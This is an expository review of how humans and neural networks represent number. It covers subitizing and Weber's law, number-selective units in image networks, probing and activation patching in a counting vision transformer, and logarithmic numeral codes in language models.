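# What studies of counting inside neural networks show about emergent abilities

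## How people judge number, and how a network's counting is examined

Counting is among the simplest tasks researchers give artificial neural networks, and the answers are easy to check. Yet networks that write fluent prose or describe photographs have miscounted short lists and small groups of objects. To find out why, researchers record a network's internal activity while it answers a counting question and look for the number there. Sometimes they find the correct number even though the network's answer is wrong. For example, a language model may answer "8" when asked about a list of one word repeated ten times, while a probe, a simple model trained to estimate the count from the network's activity, outputs ten.

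Such cases bear on the study of emergent abilities, which seem absent in smaller models and appear abruptly in larger ones. Researchers dispute whether these jumps are real or come from the way they score answers. If a count exists inside a model before the model can output it, that would matter to the dispute and to any forecast of the next jump.

For some 150 years, psychologists have tried to infer how the mind represents number. For most of that time, their only evidence was people's errors and response times. Much of the vocabulary used to describe counting in networks comes from their work, as does a warning about how much behaviour alone can reveal about the way number is represented.

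### Subitizing, estimation and counting

People who see three dots for a fraction of a second can name the number at once, almost without error. Psychologists call this fast, accurate judgment subitizing, and it works for sets of up to about four items. For larger sets, people can either count the items one by one or estimate at a glance. Trick and Pylyshyn (1994), in *Why are small and large numbers enumerated differently?*, report that each additional item adds 40 to 100 milliseconds within the small range and 250 to 350 milliseconds beyond it, where people also make more mistakes.

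Counting is slow because people have to attend to the items in turn and keep track of which ones they have visited. Thompson, Sheahan and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-shot counting with a dual-stream neural network model*, point out that when items are identical, a person who glances three times can't tell from the items' appearance whether they saw three items or saw two and returned to the first. They also need a record of where they looked. Patients with damage to the posterior parietal cortex on both sides of the brain often have difficulty counting or locating objects. Crowding slows healthy people too. When Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, had people count one to eight shapes, they were slower and somewhat less accurate when the shapes overlapped.

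Estimation, by contrast, becomes less precise as the quantity grows. Psychologists attribute it to the approximate number system, a proposed system in humans and animals for estimating larger quantities. It obeys Weber's law, so the ease of telling two quantities apart depends on their ratio, not their difference. *Core systems of number* (Feigenson, Dehaene and Spelke, 2004) reviews evidence that six-month-old infants notice a change from 8 dots to 16 or from 16 to 32, but not from 8 to 12 or from 16 to 24. By ten months they can distinguish quantities in a ratio of 2 to 3, and adults can distinguish 7 to 8.

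Weber's law follows if estimates have scalar variability, meaning that their spread grows in proportion to the number estimated. The standard deviation is then w × N, where N is the true number and w, the Weber fraction, measures how imprecise the estimator is. When rats learn to press a lever N times, for example, the standard deviation of their press counts rises linearly with N. An alternative formulation places numbers on a logarithmic scale with constant noise. A small step in ln N equals the step in N divided by N, so noise of size w on the logarithmic scale gives a spread of about w × N on the ordinary one. The two formulations therefore make very similar predictions about behaviour, as Feigenson and colleagues note.

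Cheyette, Wu and Piantadosi (2024), in *Limited Information-Processing Capacity in Vision Explains Number Psychophysics*, fitted the formula to people's estimates of 1 to 15 grey squares and obtained a typical w of 0.15 for displays that lasted 450 milliseconds. Suppose a person's estimates follow a normal curve around the true number, and the person rounds each one to the nearest whole number. The answer is right whenever the error is below one half. For three items the standard deviation is 0.45, so one half is 1.11 standard deviations and about 73% of answers are right. For 20 items the standard deviation is 3, and about 13% of answers are right.

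| Items shown (N) | Standard deviation (0.15 × N) | Rounded estimates that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | over 99% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 90% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 73% |
| 4 | 0.60 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.20 | 32% |
| 20 | 3.00 | 13% |

The last row plausibly describes people guessing at 20 dots. The row for three is badly wrong, because people almost never misjudge three dots. To name three correctly 99 times in 100, a person would need a w of about 0.065, less than half the fitted value.

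*Does Subitizing Reflect Numerical Estimation?* (Revkin, Piazza and colleagues, 2008) tested whether Weber's law can explain why people judge small numbers more accurately. Eighteen adults named the number of dots in displays of 1 to 8 in one task and 10, 20 and so on up to 80 in another. The ratios between the numbers are the same in both tasks, so under Weber's law anyone who never misses 3 should hardly ever miss 30. A mask after the dots and a one-second limit on answers prevented counting, and intensive training with feedback offset the participants' greater familiarity with small numbers. A single Weber fraction could not explain the results. Participants made essentially no errors with one to four dots but often erred at 20 and 30. The standard deviation of their answers, divided by the mean answer, averaged 0.05 in the small task and 0.23 in the large one, and within the small task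 it rose abruptly between four and five dots.

### One system or two

The oldest explanation is that people judge small sets with a separate mechanism. Trick and Pylyshyn argued that early vision has a small number of indexes, which work like fingers pointing at objects and attach to several objects in parallel, before the person attends to them. A person can tell the number at once unless there are more objects than indexes, in which case attention has to move from item to item and response time rises.

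Feigenson and colleagues made a similar distinction in infants and other animals. They proposed one core system for approximate magnitudes and another that tracks a few distinct individuals. In one experiment, infants of 10 and 12 months watched an experimenter hide crackers in two buckets and then crawled to one. They chose the larger amount with one cracker against two and with two against three, but chose at random with one against four. Under Weber's law, one against four should be easier than two against three, so the ratio cannot explain the failure. Instead, the infants seem to have been limited to tracking about three objects per bucket. Rhesus monkeys in a similar test chose correctly between three and four apple slices but failed with three against eight. The review left open whether the same tracking system explains subitizing in adults.

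Revkin and colleagues used differences between individuals to test whether subitizing and estimation are separate. If a single estimation mechanism handled every number, people who judge large quantities more precisely should also be able to subitize larger numbers. The correlation between participants' Weber fractions and their subitizing ranges was −0.03. This is consistent with two mechanisms, but the experiment had fewer than twenty participants and could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

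The rival explanation assumes only a limit on how much information vision can take in. Cheyette and colleagues describe an earlier version from 2020, in which a system that can hold a fixed amount of information allocates it to the numbers people meet most often. A number n turns up in daily life roughly in proportion to 1/n², so the best allocation represents small numbers exactly and large ones approximately. That version did not explain how vision gets from a scene to a number. The 2024 model starts at an earlier stage, with the locations of objects, and does not optimise for number.

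The model views a grid of 7 by 7 cells, some of them filled. Its prior expectation for a scene s with n filled cells is

P(s) ∝ 1 / (n² × C(49, n)),

where C(49, n) is the number of ways to place n items in 49 cells. A loss function L(s, s′) penalises the memory s′ for missed objects and for objects that were never there. The model then seeks the distribution of memories Q(s′|s) with the lowest expected loss, subject to a cap of B bits on how far Q may move from the prior. The solution is

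Q(s′|s) ∝ P(s′) × exp(−P(s) L(s, s′) / λ),

with λ set for each scene so that the cap holds. Adding up the probabilities of all remembered scenes with k objects gives the probability that the person reports k.

The formula for the prior explains why a break should fall near four. Remembering one scene exactly takes −log₂ P(s) bits, which is about 18 bits for three filled cells, 22 for four, 26 for five and 30 for six. From people's estimates, the researchers inferred a capacity of 19.2 bits for displays of 50 milliseconds, 23.4 for 150 milliseconds and 28.5 for 450 milliseconds. Those capacities are enough to remember three, four and five objects exactly. With more objects, memory becomes inexact and the implied estimates spread out as Weber's law describes, so one continuous limit produces what looks like two regimes.

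A model with adjustable parameters can fit many curves, so the stronger evidence is that a task without number gave similar parameters. One hundred people saw a grid with 1 to 15 filled cells, then a mask, then the same grid with one cell changed, and clicked on the cell they thought had changed. The capacities inferred from their clicks were 17.9, 22.5 and 28.3 bits, close to those from the estimation task, which a different hundred people performed. In a third experiment, one group of a hundred people did both tasks, and their accuracies correlated at 0.63. The model also fitted the estimates far better than Weber's law did, but at 50 milliseconds people made mistakes with very small sets that it did not predict.

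Other results support the capacity account less directly or count against it. *A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* (2025) reports that image-generating networks with a restricted encoding capacity underestimate large numbers, as people do when they see a display only briefly. This suggests the account could work, but doesn't show that brains operate this way. *On the functional independence of numerical acuity and visual working memory* treats sharpness of number judgment and visual memory as separate abilities, though it reports that both engage the same part of the parietal cortex. The infants' failure when comparing one cracker with four is also a problem for the account. Cheyette and colleagues answer that infants have succeeded at such ratios in other experiments, and that their model can fit the cracker data within the margin of error. They also do not claim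 that there is one system instead of two. They propose that the system for picking out objects feeds the system for number, which is much closer to Trick and Pylyshyn's view than the usual description of the debate suggests.

Experiments on attention have not settled whether people judge small and large numbers with the same mechanism, partly because the same result fits both views. In *Modulating Attentional Load*, Vetter, Butterworth and Bahrami (2008) had people judge number while doing a second task. Accuracy on small sets fell severely, which contradicts the idea that subitizing happens before attention, and Vetter and colleagues concluded that a single mechanism serves all numbers. *Subitizing but not estimation of numerosity requires attentional resources* (2010) used similar methods, but the contrast in its title suggests a difference in kind. *Groupitizing* reports that a distracting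 task lowers precision for small sets to the level typical of larger ones. This could happen if an estimator always runs and a second mechanism, which needs attention, helps with the first few items, or if a single system has less attention available.

Recordings from single nerve cells offered a way around this problem. University Hospital Bonn's *Nerve cells can detect small numbers of things better than large numbers* (2023) describes an experiment by Esther Kutter, Florian Mormann, Andreas Nieder and their colleagues with 17 epilepsy patients who had fine electrodes in the temporal lobe in preparation for surgery. The patients saw dots for half a second and said whether the number was odd or even. They made almost no mistakes with up to four dots. Many of the cells had a preferred number. A cell that prefers seven also fires, more weakly, for six and eight, and still more weakly for five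 and nine. Cells that prefer small numbers were more selective. The researchers attribute this to inhibition. When a cell for three fires, it suppresses the cells for two and four. They found no such mechanism among cells for five, six or eight.

This is the most direct evidence for a boundary near four, and the researchers read it as support for two mechanisms. The recorded cells encode small numbers more sharply, but it is harder to tell from their firing rates whether an additional system produces the sharpness or a single system devotes more capacity to small numbers. Brain imaging gives a reason for caution, because *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* reports that displays of 1 to 7 items and displays of 1 to 64 items engage a similar network of number maps in the same cortical regions. *Absolute Numerosity Discrimination as a Case Study in Comparative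 Vertebrate Intelligence* also reports that in people, monkeys and birds, a cell's tuning broadens as its preferred number grows, so some difference between small and large numbers would exist even without a boundary.

Later work has not repeated the single-cell test at the boundary. The Bonn and Tübingen group's next recordings, reported in Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, concern empty sets. Behavioural tests still disagree. In *Adaptation biases the parallel perception of subitized numerosities*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had people look at 50 dots for a while, which makes later displays of moderate size seem less numerous. This did not change judgments of one to four dots of a single colour, but it did affect small numbers when people had to take in several at once. *Kicking the mental number line* cites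 several studies that found no clear break between small and large sets, and suggests that task and attention may create the break when one appears.

A sharp change in performance at four items, in a person or a machine, does not establish that two mechanisms are involved. With a network, researchers can at least record all of the activity and change any part of it.

### Reading and changing a network's activity

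Most language models that researchers have examined are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector of numbers at each token position. Each layer adds its output to this vector, which is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention first moves information between positions, so the tokens at the end of a question can receive information from every item in a list. The MLP block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the output weights convert the final position's vector into a score, or logit, for every possible next token. A vision-language model joins an image encoder to a language model and gives text answers to questions about pictures.

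A linear probe is a linear model that researchers train to read a quantity, here the count, from this internal activity. If h is the vector at some layer and position, the probe computes a·h + b, and the researchers choose a and b so that the result matches the true count on a set of examples. They then test the probe on new examples. Information is called decodable if a probe can read it, whether or not the network uses it. Researchers can train a probe at each layer to see where a count appears and where it fades. *NumerosityVLM* (2026) does this along the whole path from picture to answer in a vision-language model.

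Probes can mislead in at least two ways. They may pick up something that merely correlates with number, such as the length of a list or the total area of the dots. Such features can also affect people's judgments of number. Testolin, Dolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Perception of visual numerosity in humans and machines*, asked 40 people which of two clouds had more dots, and only five showed no influence from the size or spacing of the dots. The researchers also trained a linear classifier on the internal activity of image networks to make the same choice. Early in the networks' training, the dots' total perimeter predicted the classifier's choices better than their number did. A linear probe may also do the counting itself, because it can add, if every item leaves its own mark in the activity and the probe sees all the marks together.

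The logit lens applies the model's own output weights to an intermediate layer to show what the model would answer from that layer, so it needs no training. If the lens shows "10" at one layer and "8" at the last, processing between them changed the answer. The lens only detects a number in a form that the output weights can decode, so it can miss a count that a probe detects.

Activation patching tests whether particular activity inside a model affects its answer. Researchers run the model on a list of ten items and again on a list of seven, copy the activity at a chosen layer and position from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes. If it changes from "10" to "7", that is good evidence that the copied activity carries the count and that later layers use it. The two lists need to be otherwise alike, or the patch may carry over some other difference. A patch that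 has no effect is hard to interpret, because the model may keep a second copy of the number elsewhere.

### Three kinds of failure

In principle, researchers can use these tools to trace a wrong answer to one of three causes. One is a missing circuit, meaning that no part of the network computes the count. In that case, probes at every layer and position predict the count no better than cues such as list length would, and patching in activity from a list of another size does not move the answer towards that size. This diagnosis is always provisional, because the network may hold the count in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

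An imprecise count is a failure in which the network's count is too coarse to give the exact number. The probe's readings centre on the right value but scatter around it, and the model's answers scatter similarly. With a w of 0.15, as in the table above, a typical reading of 20 would be off by three. Patching would shift the network's answers to roughly the right value. Better output weights would not fix the error, since the network does not represent the exact number.

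In a readout failure, the network computes an adequate count, but the count does not determine the answer. The count may never reach the position where the model produces its answer, or later layers or the output weights may shift the answer to another number. A probe that gives the right count on examples the model gets wrong suggests a readout failure. The evidence is stronger if the answer improves when researchers copy the count to where it is needed or retrain only the output weights. The list of ten words with the answer "8" looks like a readout failure.

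Whether a counting error reflects a readout failure or a missing circuit depends on what one accepts as a count. Budny and colleagues cite evidence that image encoders hold enough information for simple visual tasks, including counting, and that the language models attached to them fail to decode it. But a photograph also holds enough information to count the objects in it. If the encoder has recorded where the objects are but nothing has added them up, the count is still missing, even if a probe trained to add them up performs well.

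## Image networks: units tuned to number, and whether they are used

In 2019, neuroscientists studied a network trained to name the objects in photographs, a task with no obvious need for counting. They reported that almost a tenth of the units in one layer responded selectively to number. A unit is the network's counterpart of a nerve cell and responds to an image with a single value. Other researchers soon found similar units in networks with random weights, and then found that most of these units no longer appeared selective for number in a larger test. Whether such units amount to an ability to judge number depends on what the test measures and on whether anything in the network uses them.

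### How researchers identify number units

Stoianov and Zorzi reported an early case in 2012. According to the review *Numerosities and Other Magnitudes in the Brains*, their network learned from 51,200 unlabeled images with up to 32 objects. Its only task was to build an internal model from which it could reconstruct the images, which *An emergentist perspective on the origin of number sense* likens to learning by observation. Some units became sensitive to number. Their responses were monotonic, meaning that they changed in one direction as the number of objects grew rather than peaking at a particular number. *Probabilistic Models and Generative Neural Networks* explains that the network itself gave no answers about number, so Stoianov and Zorzi trained a linear readout on its top layer to compare quantities.

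*A Rate-Distortion Perspective on the Emergence of Number Sense* describes later networks of this kind, which learned to reconstruct images of 1 to 50 squares. In the network with the largest encoding capacity, a linear regression on the compressed image estimated the number of squares with an average error of 1.71. The error grew with the number of squares, as it does in people.

*Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) reported units of a different kind, each of which responds most to one preferred number. The units were in a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect local features. The network learned to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories and correctly classified 49.9% of new photographs. Nasr and colleagues then removed the layers that choose the category and showed the rest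 of the network 336 images, each with either 1 dot or an even number of dots from 2 to 30.

The images came in three sets, each with seven images per number. In the standard set, the dots were about the same size, so their total area grew with their number. One control set kept total area and density constant. The other varied the shapes and kept the outline around the whole group constant. A unit that only measured total area would respond to number in the standard set but not in the set with constant area.

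To find units that respond to number in the same way in all three sets, Nasr and colleagues used a two-way analysis of variance. It splits a unit's response to each image into parts:

response = μ + a(n) + b(s) + c(n, s) + noise,

where μ is the unit's average response, a(n) is the effect of the number n, b(s) is the effect of the stimulus set s, and c(n, s) is their interaction, which is present if number affects the unit differently in different sets. A unit counted as number-selective if the effect of number was significant (p < 0.01) and the other two effects were not. Of the 37,632 units in the last layer, 3,601 passed, or 9.6%.

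A unit's tuning curve shows its average response to each number. More than half of the selective units responded most strongly to one or two. The curves for larger numbers were wider, but on a logarithmic scale their width hardly changed, in line with the logarithmic formulation of Weber's law. The curves closely resembled those of number-selective neurons in monkey prefrontal cortex. Part of this resemblance would appear even if the responses were noise, because sorting units by their strongest response and averaging each group produces a peak at that group's number, so only the gradual decline on either side of the peak is informative.

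The selection method also affects whether researchers find peaked or monotonic units. In language models, *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) found no peaked units after selecting units by their linear correlation with number. When the selection used a curved fit instead, up to 43% of the selected units in some models were peaked.

Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the selective units could support a number task. They fed the units' responses to a second, small network and trained it to judge whether two images had the same number of dots. It was right for 81% of new pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. When it was wrong, the units' average response to their preferred number was 91% of its level on correct trials. Nasr and colleagues took this as evidence that the units' tuning matters for performance. This is true of the small network, which had no other input,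 but the experiment did not test whether the original network used number in its own task of recognising objects.

### Untrained networks and larger tests

In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) randomly shuffled the weights of the filters in each convolutional layer of AlexNet, a well-known image network. The shuffled network also had units tuned to number. Kim and colleagues published a full study in 2021, and their institute, KAIST, presents it as evidence that innate abilities can arise from the statistics of random connections between successive layers. But the result could equally mean that the test for number tuning is too easy to pass.

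Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, concluded that the test was flawed. They repeated the analysis on an object-recognition network of the same design, using more images for each combination of number and stimulus set. The share of selective units fell from 9.6% with 7 images to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80. In a network with random weights, 12.8% of the units passed with 7 images, more than in the trained network, and that share also fell rapidly with more images. Zhang and Wu argue that 336 images were far too few for a layer of 37,632 units.

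That explanation is incomplete. The analysis tests each unit separately, so the size of the layer does not affect the percentage that pass by chance. If no unit responded to number, only about 1% should show a significant effect of number. A more likely cause of the decline is the other half of the criterion, which requires that the stimulus set have no significant effect. A real effect of the stimulus set can easily go undetected in a small sample.

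A rough calculation shows how strongly this depends on the number of images. Suppose a unit's average responses to the three sets differ with a standard deviation one tenth as large as the variation between images of the same kind. With 7 images per combination, the analysis detects this difference about 16% of the time, so it usually classifies the unit as unaffected by the stimulus set. The detection rate rises to about 59% with 20 images and over 99% with 80. Units that fail the larger tests may still respond to number, but they also respond to size, spacing or shape. Zhang and Wu's result is strong evidence against abstract number detectors in the object-recognition network, but it does not show that the network has no information about number.

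For comparison, Zhang and Wu trained a network of the same design to say which of 16 numbers of dots an image showed. It was right 95.6% of the time, and 68.4% of its units were selective. About 60% still passed with 100 images per combination, so the larger test does not eliminate every selective unit. They then made the dots vary 50% more in size than in training. Accuracy fell to 64.2%, and with 100 images per combination no unit passed. The network was still right about ten times as often as it would have been by guessing, so units that pass this test are not necessary for judging number.

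Its accuracy stayed high for one, two and four dots, which Zhang and Wu compare with subitizing. But the spacing of the possible answers could produce the same pattern. An estimator with a Weber fraction of 0.15 that chose the nearest available answer would be right about 95% of the time for two dots, 90% for four and 73% for six, without any special mechanism for small sets.

A network can also be trained on number without learning it. Wu, Zhang and Shu (2018), in *Cognitive Deficit of Deep Learning in Numerosity*, trained a network to report how many white circles an image contained, from one to six, which it did almost perfectly. With triangles its accuracy was 45%, and its errors were mostly overcounts. It called three triangles "four" 61% of the time and almost always called a single white ring "two" or "three". A triangle has more edge than a circle of the same area, and a ring has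 an inner edge as well as an outer one. The network may have learned to measure the amount of edge, which grew with the number of circles in training. If so, it had no circuit for counting objects.

### Number in the activity of many units

Even if few units respond to number alone, a network could still represent number in the combined activity of many units that respond to several things. In *Learning-induced reorganization of number neurons and emergence of numerical representations*, Mistry, Strock and colleagues (2023) trained an object-recognition network to identify how many dots, from one to nine, an image contained, and it reached 99.6% accuracy. In its last layer, 86% of the units responded both to number and to features such as dot size. None of these units would count as number-selective by Nasr and colleagues' criterion.

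Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025), in *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, asked whether Zhang and Wu's selective units had disappeared because networks that learn from photographs process dots poorly. They created images of everyday objects and trained networks to recognize objects, classify number or do both. When tested on 16,000 images, every network had fewer than 0.4% of its units selective for number. The networks trained on number still classified it well, though less accurately for kinds of object they had never seen. Brandes and colleagues suggest that these networks encode number in patterns of activity across many units. To count as selective, a unit's response also had to show no effect of the kind of image. Hardly any unit could meet that requirement with so many images, so the low percentages are weak evidence about how the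 networks work.

It is less clear whether object recognition alone produces such a code. Decoders that Brandes and colleagues trained on each layer of their object-recognition network classified number poorly. In *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity*, however, Chapalain, Thirion and Eger (2024) could decode number in photorealistic scenes from object-recognition networks even when the objects and backgrounds changed, but not from untrained networks. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes* likewise reports that the group activity of units in a trained AlexNet encodes number in real scenes, and that this depends on training. Brandes and colleagues point out that their decoders had to distinguish 16 closely spaced numbers, while those of Chapalain and colleagues had to distinguish six widely spaced ones. If that explains the different results,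 these networks encode number imprecisely.

*Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense* (Cho, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows that two networks can give similar results on the usual tests and still differ. In AlexNet, 7.7% of the units were number-selective before training and 5.7% after it. A linear classifier that compared two dot images was right 84.5% of the time with the untrained network and 85.4% with the trained one. Cho and colleagues then used images with both black and white dots and asked which image had the higher proportion of white ones. In the hard trials, where that image had fewer white dots, the classifier was at chance (49.9%) with the untrained network and reached 60.6% with the trained one.

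They explain the difference by the directions in which activity varies. For each network, they averaged the activity over all proportions to find the directions in which it changes with number, and over all numbers to find those in which it changes with proportion. In all 12 models they tested, training increased the angle between the two sets of directions. The angle matters if one wants to remove one quantity without affecting the other. To do this, Cho and colleagues replaced the activity x with

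x − V Vᵀ(x − μ),

where the columns of V are the directions for proportion and μ is the average activity. This removes all variation in those directions. The more closely the directions for number align with them, the more information about number is lost too.

When Cho and colleagues widened or narrowed the angle by up to 15 degrees, decoders for number and proportion remained about equally accurate. But with a narrower angle, removing one quantity made decoding the other less accurate than before. A probe's accuracy therefore does not show whether a network represents number separately from other quantities. And because the researchers trained these decoders, the experiments do not show whether or how the networks use number.

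### A vision transformer that counts to ten

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that does give a number as its answer, so they could test which parts of its activity affect that answer. The network is a vision transformer, which splits an image into square patches and keeps a vector for each one, as a language model does for each token. An extra vector, the CLS token, collects information from the patches through attention, and the output weights compute the answer from it after the last of the 12 layers. Huang and Chang took a model pretrained on photographs and fine-tuned it to count from one to ten. After fine-tuning, it made no errors on the training or test images.

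The images contained black squares that filled one patch and rectangles that filled three. In the main example, one image had a square and a rectangle and the other had only the square, so the right answers were 2 and 1. Huang and Chang copied activity from one run into the other, one layer at a time, and measured how much the difference between the logits for "2" and "1" changed.

| Experiment | Activity copied | From the run with | Into the run with | Change in the answer | Layers where this works |
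|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rectangle | two objects | one object | 1 to 2 | early |
| 2 | Empty patches where the rectangle would be | one object | two objects | 2 to 1 | early |
| 3 | Square | two objects | one object | 1 to 2 | middle |
| 4 | Square | one object | two objects | 2 to 1 | middle |
| 5 | CLS token | two objects | one object | 1 to 2 | final |
| 6 | CLS token | one object | two objects | 2 to 1 | final |

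The results for the early layers are unsurprising, since copying the rectangle's patches there is like pasting a rectangle into the image. Experiments 3 and 4 are more informative because the square is in the same place in both images, so copying its activity doesn't add or remove a shape. The answer still changes, so by the middle layers the square's patch carries information about what else is in the image.

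Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the count from a single object patch, a single background patch or the CLS token. In the early layers, all the probes were inaccurate. In the middle layers, the probe on the CLS token became over 90% accurate, although copying the CLS token there had no effect on the answer. The probe on the object patches improved only gradually and was still inaccurate in the layers where copying a patch changed the answer. It exceeded 90% in the final layers, where copying the patches no longer had any effect.

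| Layers | Object patch: count decodable? | Object patch: copying changes the answer? | CLS token: count decodable? | CLS token: copying changes the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | no | yes | no | no |
| Middle | weakly | yes | yes, over 90% | no |
| Final | yes, over 90% | no | yes | yes |

Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the patches to the CLS token. Replacing the CLS token at that stage has little effect because later layers add to it from the unchanged patches. By the final layers, they suggest, this transfer is over, so the patches no longer affect the answer. In the very last layer, the design guarantees this because the output weights read only the CLS token. In the layers just before it, the patches could still have affected the answer, so the experiment was needed to show that they didn't.

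A patch can change the answer even when a probe can barely read the count from it, which is harder to explain. The experiments with more objects suggest that each patch holds only part of the information. In one, Huang and Chang removed two squares from an image with three objects, leaving a rectangle. Copying the rectangle's activity from the full image raised the answer from 1 to 2 in some middle layers, but never to 3. In an image with four objects, copying the activity of the rectangle and one square raised the answer from 1 to 3 in two of the layers, but adding another square never raised it to 4. A precise count could be spread over many patches at this stage, and the probes could not have detected it because each read one patch at a time.

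The study covers a single trained model and 1,000 simple images. Every object fits the patch grid exactly, while objects in photographs overlap and cross patch borders. Huang and Chang ran the patching experiments on 20 image pairs and report the same pattern throughout, but a network with a different design or training run might move the count differently. The model also made no mistakes on its test images, so the study cannot show what happens inside a network when it miscounts.

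It does show how a probe could lead to the wrong diagnosis of one. Suppose a similar network gave wrong answers while a probe on its final object patches recovered the right count. This would look like a readout failure, but the count in those patches might be a by-product that no later step could use. A researcher who probed only single patches in the middle layers might conclude that the circuit was missing when the network was still computing the count.

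### From a number code to an ability

A network can also develop a number code that covers larger numbers than its training task did. Kondapaneni and Perona (2021), in *A Number Sense as an Emergent Property of the Manipulating Brain*, trained a network on pairs of images to tell whether someone had added an object, removed one or only shaken the container. No scene had more than three objects. When they later showed the network up to 30 objects, its internal representations lay along a line, almost perfectly ordered by number, and scenes with zero to six objects formed separate clusters. But the network became steadily worse at its task as the number of objects rose above three. For four to six objects, this looks like a failure to use the number code, since the clusters show that the network distinguishes these numbers. For larger sets, the code itself is less precise, which would make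 it harder to detect that one object had been added.

If such codes were the beginnings of a later ability, researchers might be able to forecast the ability by looking for them. Mistry and colleagues' network allows a limited test, because it had number-selective units before it learned to name numbers. Its accuracy rose from 13.1%, close to chance, to 77% after one pass through the training images and 97.5% after five. Yet in the last layer only 2.9% of the original number-selective units kept their preferred number. When Mistry and colleagues disconnected these persistent units from the output, accuracy was still 99.7%, and with only these units connected it was 25%. The 99.7% figure is weak evidence that the units were unimportant, since they were a tiny part of the layer and removing so few might not have lowered accuracy whatever they did. The turnover is more informative, because most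 of the units that represented number at the end were not the ones a researcher would have picked out at the start.

A tuning curve or an accurate probe can show that a layer contains information about number in a form that a simple readout could use. Only an intervention such as patching can show whether the network uses that information, and this works only if the network's answers already depend on number. Before an ability appears, a probe can identify information the network might come to use, but it can't show whether or when the network will use it.

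## Language models' number representations compared with Weber's law

Representing the numeral "40" is different from counting forty things. To count, a network has to combine information about many items. A numeral already names its quantity, so a language model only has to learn what the symbol means, which it can do from how people use numbers in text. A model could learn this well and still miscount a list. Answering a counting question takes both abilities, because the model has to turn whatever count it holds into a numeral.

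Researchers disagree about how language models represent numerals. Some find a logarithmic scale, consistent with Weber's law in people. Others find that models store each digit separately or represent numbers with repeating waves. Studies often report these different codes in the same models.

### Testing for a logarithmic scale

Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, used representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between a network's internal vectors with the distances a theory predicts. Cacioli put 26 numerals from 1 to 1,000 into five short sentences and recorded the vector at the numeral in every layer. Averaging over the sentences gave one vector per number, and so 325 pairs of numbers to compare. The two main theories predict these distances:

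linear scale: d(n₁, n₂) = |n₁ − n₂|

logarithmic scale: d(n₁, n₂) = |ln n₁ − ln n₂|

The numbers 10 and 20 are as far apart as 500 and 1,000 on the logarithmic scale, but on the linear scale the second pair is 50 times as far apart as the first. Cacioli ranked the 325 pairs by measured distance and by predicted distance, then correlated the two rankings. Cacioli also shuffled the number labels 10,000 times to find out how high a correlation could arise by chance.

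The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 16 of the later layers examined in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Its correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.96 across tests with numbers, durations and distances, although the paper also gives 0.68 as the lowest R², a different measure of fit. For numbers in Llama, the correlations peaked at 0.93 to 0.96, against 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear scale. In a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, correlations were lower, but the logarithmic scale again fitted better. The base version of Llama, which was not trained to follow instructions, reached 0.95, so the model acquires this geometry while learning to predict text.

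Because the correlation uses only ranks, it cannot distinguish a logarithmic scale from other scales that compress large numbers similarly. A number's digit count also rises with its logarithm, but Cacioli estimates that digit count explains only 8–15% of the variation in distance, compared with 55–63% for the logarithm.

How well a logarithmic scale fits depends on the range of numbers tested. In *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), Cacioli tested numbers from 70 to 130, where the logarithm varies little. The logarithm's best correlation with the models' representations was 0.44 in Llama and 0.14 in Mistral. Adding a fixed extra distance between two-digit and three-digit numbers raised these to 0.68 and 0.32. The logarithm therefore describes the broad layout from 1 to 1,000, but the written form of the numerals strongly affects distances between neighbouring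 numbers.

### Whether the models use the scale

Cacioli also asked the models which of two quantities, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", was larger. Llama was right 78.5% of the time, Mistral 74.8% and Qwen 83.9%. Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger quantity was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times the smaller. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.36), which is within the human range.

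That estimate makes Llama look more like a person than its answers do. *The Approximate Number System Acuity Redefined* gives a standard formula for comparisons on a logarithmic scale with constant noise:

P(correct) = Φ(ln(n₁/n₂) / (√2 × w)),

where n₁ is the larger number, w is the Weber fraction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With w = 0.20, accuracy should be about 57% at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100% at a ratio of 3. Llama did much better than this on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones, so most of its errors probably have some other source than imprecise magnitudes.

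Mistral's accuracy depended more on the difference between the quantities than on their ratio. Mistral also scored 50% when comparing plain digits, which Cacioli attributes to a failure to read out the magnitude. But the same paper reports that it scored 99.4% on digit comparisons in another experiment, so the failure must depend at least partly on how the question is asked.

*LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (Yuchi, Du and Eisner, 2026) provides stronger evidence of a readout failure. Seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. They were correct 50–70% of the time, while linear probes on their internal activity identified the larger number in over 93% of cases. Because a probe could do the comparing itself if the activity contained both magnitudes, Yuchi and colleagues also decoded the two magnitudes separately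 and compared them. In four of the models, the direct probe did much better than this method on close pairs, which suggests that those models had already made the comparison. The researchers did not intervene on this activity while the models answered, so they could not show where the comparison was lost.

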